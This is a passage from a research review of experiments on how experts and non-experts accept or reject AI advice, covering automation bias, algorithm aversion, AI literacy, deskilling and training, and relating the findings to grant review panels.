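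Across these studies, expertise usually shrinks the effect of wrong advice. It seems to remove the effect only in small studies where the expert had learnt to recognise the specific mistake the AI made. Experts' remaining errors may be concentrated in harder cases, as the chest X-ray results suggest. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on difficult cases. Neither result shows that hard cases make up a larger share of experts' errors than of novices'. To test that, researchers would need to give both groups enough easy and hard cases with both right and wrong advice.

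### Years, skill and confidence

A chemistry professor with thirty years' experience may be reviewing a proposal on a technique she has never used. She may be confident in her judgement, but she has less skill at this task than a postdoc who uses the technique every week. The experiments suggest that skill at the task protects an assessor from wrong AI advice more than long experience or confidence does.

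Years of experience alone are a poor guide to whether an assessor will resist wrong advice. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but neither years nor any other characteristic the researchers measured predicted who would always follow wrong advice. The moderately experienced readers in the aneurysm study had worked in radiology for five to six and a half years but had at most three years in neuroradiology, while the neuroradiologists had at least four. The study therefore can't separate general experience from skill with brain scans.

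*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which expert players of a question-answering game could use an AI's answers. Stronger players' trust matched the AI's performance better than weaker players' did, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22%. The AI misled the players in 1.7% of opportunities, and they missed its help in 3.9%. These players can learn how good they are by competing, but panel members seldom have a similar way to find out.

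Many studies measure expertise by asking people how expert they are, which can confuse confidence with skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reviews earlier work and concludes that people who feel more capable are less willing to defer to outside advice. But resisting advice doesn't show that someone can recognise errors. Among the pathologists, those with more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while higher confidence during the AI-assisted readings went with more reliance on it. A funder therefore learns little from an assessor's stated confidence unless it knows whether she had already seen the AI's output.

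Experts in these studies also tend to care more about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts experiments by whether they found automation bias. In all four that found none, domain experts did tasks like their own work. Five that found it used online crowd workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that crowd workers had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, a specialist who skims a proposal might lose some of the protection that studies attribute to her knowledge.

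Military cadets are another group whose training and motivation are hard to separate. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then reconsider after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of similar members of the public. But the cadets learn about AI as well as warfare, and expect to use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training caused the difference.

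### From scans to proposals

Radiologists reading scans and panel members scoring proposals both judge many cases under pressure, often with incomplete evidence, and place them on a short scale. The emergency physicians in the chest X-ray experiment are a reasonable model for panel members working outside their specialty, who know the general subject but may not know its common mistakes.

Radiologists probably have better opportunities than proposal reviewers to learn to recognise wrong AI advice. They see the same kinds of image repeatedly, and biopsies or later scans sometimes reveal whether they were right, although many physicians never hear the outcome of a diagnosis. A reviewer might see only a few dozen proposals a year, each with a different aim, and gets little feedback on her verdicts. Twenty years on panels may teach her what other members like without making her better at recognising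 a wrong AI verdict.

Conditions on a review panel also differ from those in a radiology reading room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A reviewer who must defend her score to specialists might check an AI's claims more carefully than a radiologist in an online experiment, but one who submits scores alone might not. A field experiment with expert and community screeners at MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, is closer to panel conditions, though it also concerns the effect of written reasons.

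On a panel, subject knowledge should help most with claims a specialist can check against what she knows. If the AI review calls a method untested, someone who has used it will probably catch the mistake, and a generalist may not. Subject knowledge should help less with the overall verdict, because a specialist has more reasons for her opinion than a generalist does but no established answer to check the AI against.

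## When do experts reject AI advice that is right?

An expert's reasons for her own opinion can lead her to reject correct AI advice, though they also help her resist wrong advice. Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots, because simple formulas often predict better than experts. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that formulas were on average about 10% better than human forecasters at predicting health and behaviour, yet many people still preferred the human forecast.

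### Losing faith after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on why people reject algorithms' predictions. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how accurate each one was. Others made 15 predictions themselves and got the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

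Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for choosing themselves. But participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This happened in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including two in which the model's errors were about half as large as people's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions. For 83% of them, the model did better than the human, but they were still reluctant to choose it.

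In one experiment, people had to predict the rank of each American state by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. It was therefore reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model after seeing it work. But they were wrong to have only about as much confidence in it as in the human forecaster, and most of them then bet on the human.

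*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that this aversion disappeared as the past AI errors that researchers described to participants became smaller.

The participants were students and online workers who received feedback that panels seldom get. But a panel member who catches an AI summary giving the wrong sample size might then ignore its correct warning that the budget exceeds the cap. Whether she should depends on whether the tool also misreads budgets, which she can't learn from one mistake. She might also think she is better than any software at spotting an unusual proposal. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants likewise rated human forecasters above the model at finding underappreciated candidates, although the model's forecasts were better overall.

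### Professionals who take little advice

People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164), and let them guess again. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought it came from other people. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to favour the model, or to have no preference, before they saw it make mistakes.

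Logg and colleagues then compared 301 online workers with 70 American national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government. Both groups guessed the weight and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. Everyone received the same advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from people.

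The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the online workers were more accurate than the professionals with advice from the algorithm.

The professionals discounted human advice too, so their behaviour was not algorithm aversion in Dietvorst's sense. It fits an older finding that people put too much weight on their own opinions, and experts may do so more than most. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

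The evidence that professionals lost accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they discounted the advice, because accuracy was measured on only three events. Tesla missed the target by 3,770 cars, so a few thousand more sales might have changed the comparison between the groups. On the cyber question, the advice put the probability of sanctions at 12%, but sanctions came two days before the deadline, so a professional who ignored the advice may have done better.

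Online workers also relied on algorithms too little when the advice was much better than their own guess. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave participants an estimate that an algorithm had derived from 314 people's guesses. Participants should have adopted it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professionals on a task much closer to their daily work. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

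The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate. Seeing the AI's predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

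Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A simplified version of the researchers' equation contains both mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

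The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if not, given what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1. Automation neglect means that a radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own assessment, so b is smaller than d. The second mistake is calculating the strength of the AI's evidence as if she had not seen the X-ray.

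Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is an 80% chance of fluid in the chest, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI's output, taken alone, is four times as likely if there is fluid as if there isn't. If it were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the AI is responding partly to the same shadow, so given what she has seen, its output might be only 1.5 times as likely if there is fluid. The correct odds would then be 6 to 1, or 86%. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it half its weight (b = 0.5) ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%.

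Her two mistakes nearly cancel in this example, but they may not in others. If the AI had noticed nothing beyond the shadow, she should have stayed at 80%, and she reached 89% by counting the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. Ignoring the overlap, however, can make the AI's help harmful. Telling a radiologist who does this to trust the AI more could therefore make some of her diagnoses worse.

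An AI that reviews a grant proposal reads the same text as the assessor, so the same problem could arise on a panel. The overlap also changes how much an assessor should move towards the AI's score. The formula given earlier for the best weight assumed independent errors. If the errors overlap, the best weight on the AI's score is:

(V₁ − C) ÷ (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

V₁ and V₂ are again the variances of the assessor's and the AI's errors, and C is their covariance, which measures how much the errors vary together. If the AI's error variance is three times the assessor's, the best weight on the AI's score is 0.25 when the errors are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is about 0.43. An assessor who barely moves towards the AI's score may therefore be giving it the right weight.

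She also needs to know how strong the AI's evidence is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) contrasts the exact probabilities in Agarwal's experiment with the qualitative recommendations that participants in its own experiment received. A panel member who sees only "do not fund" can't tell whether the tool rated the proposal far below the funding line or just below it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have urged hospitals to divide the work in a similar way. CRANE's triage also divided the work, with the tool alone handling half the applications. But the case for doing this in radiology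 depends on an AI that outperforms most radiologists, and the models Thelwall and colleagues tested on British grant applications agreed with panel members much less than panel members agreed with one another.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current systems, though the radiologists' reasoning may have changed less.

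### When the AI alone does better

Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a chatbot in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for that half and 74% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

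The result doesn't prove that the physicians rejected right answers, because some may have asked GPT-4 narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. If a funder gave every assessor an AI review, they would all have the full review, but could still be tempted to dismiss it.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and even with GPT-4 the result did not hold for every task. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a later trial by many of the same researchers, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. The questions were more open-ended than diagnosis and so somewhat more like a panel's, although the researchers still marked the answers against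 a scoring guide written by experts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored about 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse than the better one alone on decision-making tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating content.

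Adding AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. The average combines losses from rejecting right advice with losses from accepting wrong advice, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Most of the experiments also had a known right answer, so the figure is at best a rough guide to funding decisions.

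### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Experts may also reject good advice because they get too much of it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested this with 455 online participants, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. They chose an option, read an AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every decision. The other group learnt that the AI would advise only when its input would help, and on two decisions saw "No advice available".

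The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so they tested how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice, not whether an AI can tell when it is unsure. All the advice participants received was sound. Both groups received advice on the same terms for the last two decisions.

The researchers defined experts as the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The table shows how often each group accepted the advice on the last two decisions.

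| Participants | AI advised every time | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it. The other participants accepted slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap among the experts arose mainly because those who always received advice became less likely to accept it. When their first choice was poor, they accepted the advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while the other experts accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. These percentages come from only 182 decisions, so they are imprecise.

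The researchers think that repeatedly weighing advice tires confident people. Experts reported about 20% less mental effort with the selective AI, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points. The constant AI may also have annoyed experts. On the two decisions where the selective AI would have been silent, the constant AI recommended switching to another option that was just as good, whatever the participant had chosen. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but they could easily have missed such an effect in a sample this small.

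Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to the selective AI, but their actual accuracy did not. The "experts" here were confident members of the public, so the percentages don't transfer to professional assessors. Still, a funder could reasonably try showing AI comments only where the tool has something definite to report, such as a budget over the cap. The funder would have to explain what a missing comment means, because assessors might otherwise take it as a sign that the proposal has no problems.

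### When refusing is right

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later worked out the correct ones. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

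The screeners probably managed this because they had other evidence, including the caller's account. Their case suggests a way to tell justified resistance from stubbornness. An assessor who rejects advice because she has information the AI lacks should reject wrong advice more often than right advice. If she rejects both equally often, she is rejecting advice whether or not it is right, as an overconfident assessor would.

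Override rates alone can't establish whether the advice experts rejected was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a large hospital system. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it reported no clot, but in only 84% of those where it reported one. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported.

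A radiologist who made no mistakes might also reject a larger share of the AI's alerts than of its negative results, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show a reluctance to accept the AI's findings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI detects 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 healthy patients. The radiologist would reject 45 of the 135 alerts, or 33%, and only 10 of the 865 negative results, or about 1%. Similarly, if most proposals in a competition are sound, a panel might be right to dismiss many of an AI's warnings about serious flaws.

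### Good and bad reasons to overrule an AI

The best reason to overrule an AI is that it lacks relevant information. In Agarwal's experiment, clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the AI had no access to it. The grant-scoring model in Thelwall's study was given only two sections of each application, so a panel member who had read the budget and the team description would have had good grounds to disagree with it. Her grounds would be weaker if the model had been given the whole application and she had only skimmed it.

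A known bias is a good reason to correct the AI's output, but not always to ignore it. If a tool scores every proposal a point too high, its ranking may still be useful. If it favours proposals that another AI wrote, as the two AI scorers of physics proposals seemed to, its ranking is wrong too, and an assessor can't correct it without knowing which proposals an AI wrote.

Accountability also gives an assessor a reason to be careful with AI advice. She can't defend a low score to an applicant by saying the software recommended it, so she should not adopt a verdict whose reasons she can't check. But this doesn't justify ignoring a specific criticism she could check in two minutes. Accountability can also make assessors give AI advice more weight, as it did for the radiologists who felt obliged to follow up doubtful AI findings for legal reasons.

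Overconfidence is a poor reason to reject correct advice, and experiments offer fairly direct evidence that people do so. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the right answer instead of 5, participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and chose the model less often, even though the looser target made success easier for both them and the model. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's forecast over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

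There is weaker evidence that experts reject correct AI advice to protect their status. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for taking advice from an algorithm than from a person, so an assessor might reject good AI advice to protect her reputation. They also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggested that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them. Some academics who oppose AI in research assessment may feel this way, but they may equally doubt its accuracy. The experiments can't distinguish between people protecting their status and people simply preferring their own answers, and the participants had no professional standing to lose.

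## Do people who use AI tools often trust them more, or judge them better?

Frequent users of AI tools tend to trust them more, though not in every study, and there is little evidence that use alone teaches them to tell good output from bad. Suppose a reviewer who is new to a tool accepts 40% of its valid criticisms of proposals and 20% of its invalid ones. A year later she accepts 70% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. She trusts the tool more, but she is no better at telling valid criticisms from invalid ones, because both rates rose by 30 points. If she instead accepted 70% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, her judgement of the tool's output would have improved.

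### Using AI and understanding it

People who use AI more tend to have a better opinion of it, as in the REF-AI study, but people who know more about AI can be less willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and compared their scores with their interest in using it. In one study, 401 online workers answered 17 questions and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Those with lower scores tended to report more use (a correlation of about −0.28). Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores tended to be more willing to have a chatbot help with their essays (about −0.23). In a third sample of 1,000 people, the correlation between knowledge and general openness to AI was only about −0.07.

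Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at an insurance company whether they would market AI products to people who knew more about AI or less, and all 36 chose people who knew more. But participants who scored higher on knowledge of AI were less eager to use it, even though they rated it as more capable and feared it less. The researchers' explanation is that people who don't understand how AI works are more likely to find it magical, and so are keener to use it.

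People's willingness to use AI depended on the task. Those who knew less about AI were more willing to give it tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, while those who knew more were more willing to give it tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources. Panel members who understand AI might therefore be more willing than their colleagues to let a tool check a budget, but less willing to let it judge whether an idea is original. None of these studies tested whether people would follow a wrong recommendation, so they are evidence about who wants to use AI, not about who relies on it too much.

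These findings are compatible because people can use AI without understanding it. A postdoc might ask a chatbot for help twenty times a day without knowing that the reasons it gives for an answer may not be how it reached that answer. A statistician might know this and rarely use chatbots because of it. Surveys that ask about "experience with AI" often don't separate use from understanding.

The survey of online workers may also exaggerate the link. Participants rarely used the tools, averaging about 1.8 on a five-point scale. Anyone who answered at random would average about 3 and do badly on the test, so they would look like a heavy user who knew little. The survey began with an attention check, but such checks don't catch everyone.

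All of this evidence compares different people at one time, so, like the REF-AI survey, it can't show whether using AI leads to trust or the reverse. A heavy workload could also lead someone both to use AI and to stop checking it. Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge but did not try to change it. A funder could separate these explanations by giving a randomly chosen half of its reviewers an AI tool for six months, then testing both halves on the same planted errors.

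### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on whether people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. The researchers showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants learnt which features to look for and practised on five pictures. They then completed ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds to decide in each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

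The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined familiarity (having heard about AI from friends or the news), experience (being able to program, or using applications and recognising them as AI) and knowledge (two quiz questions, which only 25 participants answered correctly). The table shows how often their statistical model predicts that people would change their answer after AI advice.

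| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

According to Horowitz and Kahn, people with no background in AI are wary of it, those with some background trust it too much, and those with a lot know when to question it. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

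The table shows a peak in reliance, but not necessarily in over-reliance. The researchers counted every change of answer, including those where the AI's advice corrected a participant's mistake.

The decline at the top of the scale is also less certain than it looks. The model's published equation gives 16% only for a perfect combined score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The equation also puts peak reliance at a score of about 0.42, higher than at least three-quarters of participants scored, while in the raw data the peak is near the average score of about 0.22. So it isn't clear whether the people who relied most on AI had an ordinary background in it or an unusually strong one. Together, background and the other factors in the model explained very little about who changed their answer.

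Horowitz and Kahn report one result on accuracy. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, they counted how often changing an answer corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. The share of good changes rose from about 50% among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is the experiment's best evidence that people with more background judge AI advice better. But it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it can't show whether the more knowledgeable participants also rejected good advice less often. They may also have differed in other ways, such as education.

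The survey dates from 2022, when many people had heard of AI only in the news, so a score that was high then might be ordinary now.

### Cadets who liked AI but doubted its accuracy

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets described earlier and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more. They were more likely to call AI exciting but less likely to think it more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed that AI was more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

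The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often, an estimated 8.3% of the time compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and opinions of AI. Cadets changed their answers about twice as often when told the aid had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the description made little difference to the public. A panel member who asked whether a tool had been tested on past proposals before deciding how seriously to take it would be behaving like the cadets.

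Background in AI doesn't explain the difference, however, because participants' background scores in the same analysis did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' average score of 0.41 was close to the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, yet they changed their answers about half as often as the public. The two scores are calculated slightly differently. Military training, motivation or the three years between the surveys may matter more than familiarity with AI.

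Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of cases. These figures probably overstate how much good advice people turned down. Judging by the number of cases, they seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those where the participant already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Judging one's own work with AI

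An assessor who works with AI also has to judge how good the result is. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (*Computers in Human Behavior*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

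Participants rated their own AI literacy, so, as with self-rated expertise, the researchers may have picked out confident people. That would still matter to a funder, which would probably also identify experienced users by asking reviewers how good they are with AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on such answers. Students rated their own AI skills and their ability to monitor their own thinking, and neither rating predicted how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task or how well they did.

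People may also misjudge how much they use AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would prefer to use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, which included sums such as 27 + 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Grant assessment is much harder than adding two numbers, but a reviewer who plans to use AI only for the difficult parts may still use it for more than that.

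Akpinar and colleagues also found that experienced users can be overconfident in judging AI output. All 69 readers in their experiment had used language models, and 71% described their understanding of them as good or in-depth. The readers were highly confident in their guesses about who had written each abstract, although they usually failed to recognise the model's work. The experiment didn't include people unfamiliar with AI, who might have done even worse.

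### Sixty patients and a wrong classification

Someone might start out trusting a tool too much and then learn from its mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would do this in two experiments with 223 participants. The physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well for both groups.

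In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both. They gave average ratings of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They also rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, but only once, at the end, so we can't tell from this whether their trust fell as the evidence accumulated.

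In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. The correct effectiveness rating was 0 for both groups. These physicians were not asked how reliable the AI was.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, a physician who gave the drug at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, and about 14 of the other 30. This difference arose only because she had given the drug to more of the first group, but it would have made the AI seem right. To discover the error, she would have had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

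This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often, yet the physicians still rated the drug differently for each group. Vinas and colleagues suggest that a tendency to look for confirmation, automation bias, and the frequent recoveries after treatment may all have contributed.

Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who liked AI, or thought this one reliable, to follow its labels more closely. In the first experiment, neither attitude made a significant difference to whom they treated.

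The task was deliberately artificial. The physicians had no medical history to consult, and their training could not help them with an invented disease. The researchers also didn't test whether the same labels from a human would have misled the physicians as much. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made similar mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. The physicians' mistake may therefore come from a general difficulty in learning from evidence that contradicts a label, rather than from anything specific to AI.

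### Losing the skill to check

Regular use of AI could also make people less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total.

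Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, a few months of routine use were enough to weaken a well-practised skill.

The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were simply less attentive on days without the AI, a problem that would be easier to reverse.

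The colonoscopy study is some of the closest evidence for Gadd and Parsons' worry that panels may one day lack experts able to check an AI's assessment. But reading a proposal critically is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and nobody seems to have measured whether assessors lose it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes one way this loss might happen. People usually slow down and check their work when they notice that a problem is difficult, but instant, fluent answers from an AI remove that sense of difficulty, so they accept the answer instead. A reviewer who always starts from an AI's list of weaknesses may get little practice at finding them herself.

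### What panel members can learn from experience

People are most likely to learn from experience when to trust an AI tool if they get quick, clear feedback on whether it was right. In Jones and colleagues' puzzles, participants got such feedback when they saw the right answers, and they learned to discount the unreliable chatbot. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study got feedback just as quickly, but it was much less clear. Some patients recover without the drug, so one patient's recovery could not show that the AI's label was right.

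Panels get feedback late, and mostly on the projects they fund. The feedback is also unclear, since a project can fail because a key researcher leaves or succeed in a way nobody expected.

Suppose an AI tool's recommendations are worthless, and half of all projects would succeed whether or not it recommended them. A panel funds 30 of the 50 proposals the tool recommends and 10 of the 50 it doesn't. Of the funded projects, 15 that the tool recommended succeed, and 5 that it didn't. The tool seems useful because three times as many successes came from its recommendations, but the success rate was 50% in both groups. Like the physicians, the panel would have produced the apparent evidence for the tool by following it. If it had funded only recommended proposals, it would have nothing to compare them with. A funder could get better evidence by funding a few proposals that the tool didn't recommend,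 but it would have to wait years for the results.

Assessors can learn faster about the parts of a tool's output that they can check. If an AI summary gives the size of a pilot study as 11 patients, a reviewer can check this against the proposal in a minute. After checking thirty such claims, she will have a reasonable idea of how often the tool gets figures wrong. A colleague who has read three hundred summaries without opening a proposal will know that they are pleasant to read, but little about how accurate they are. If this is right, a funder should care less about how often its reviewers have used AI than about how often they have checked its output.

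What a reviewer learns from using a tool for one task may not apply to its other tasks, and may become out of date when the funder replaces the model. Peters and Chin-Yee found that several newer models exaggerated research findings more than older ones did, so a reviewer's experience with an old version could lead her to trust a new one too much.

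## Does training stop assessors from accepting wrong AI output?

Training has not reliably stopped people from accepting wrong AI output. In the trial that bears most directly on expert assessors, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when a chatbot's recommendations contained errors. The course may have made them more careful, but the trial can't show this because every physician had taken it. Shorter lessons, tested mainly on students, have had mixed results. Having people practice with a tool that sometimes fails looks more promising than warning them that it might fail.

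### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. They had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

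The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The cases came in random order so that nobody could locate the errors from a pattern. The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by trained doctors, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry.

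For each patient, the physicians gave three likely diagnoses, the findings for and against them, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the researchers' registered plan, sets out the marking scheme. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. Findings and next steps earned one point if partly correct and two if completely correct, and the top diagnosis earned one or two points in a similar way. The researchers converted the total to a percentage.

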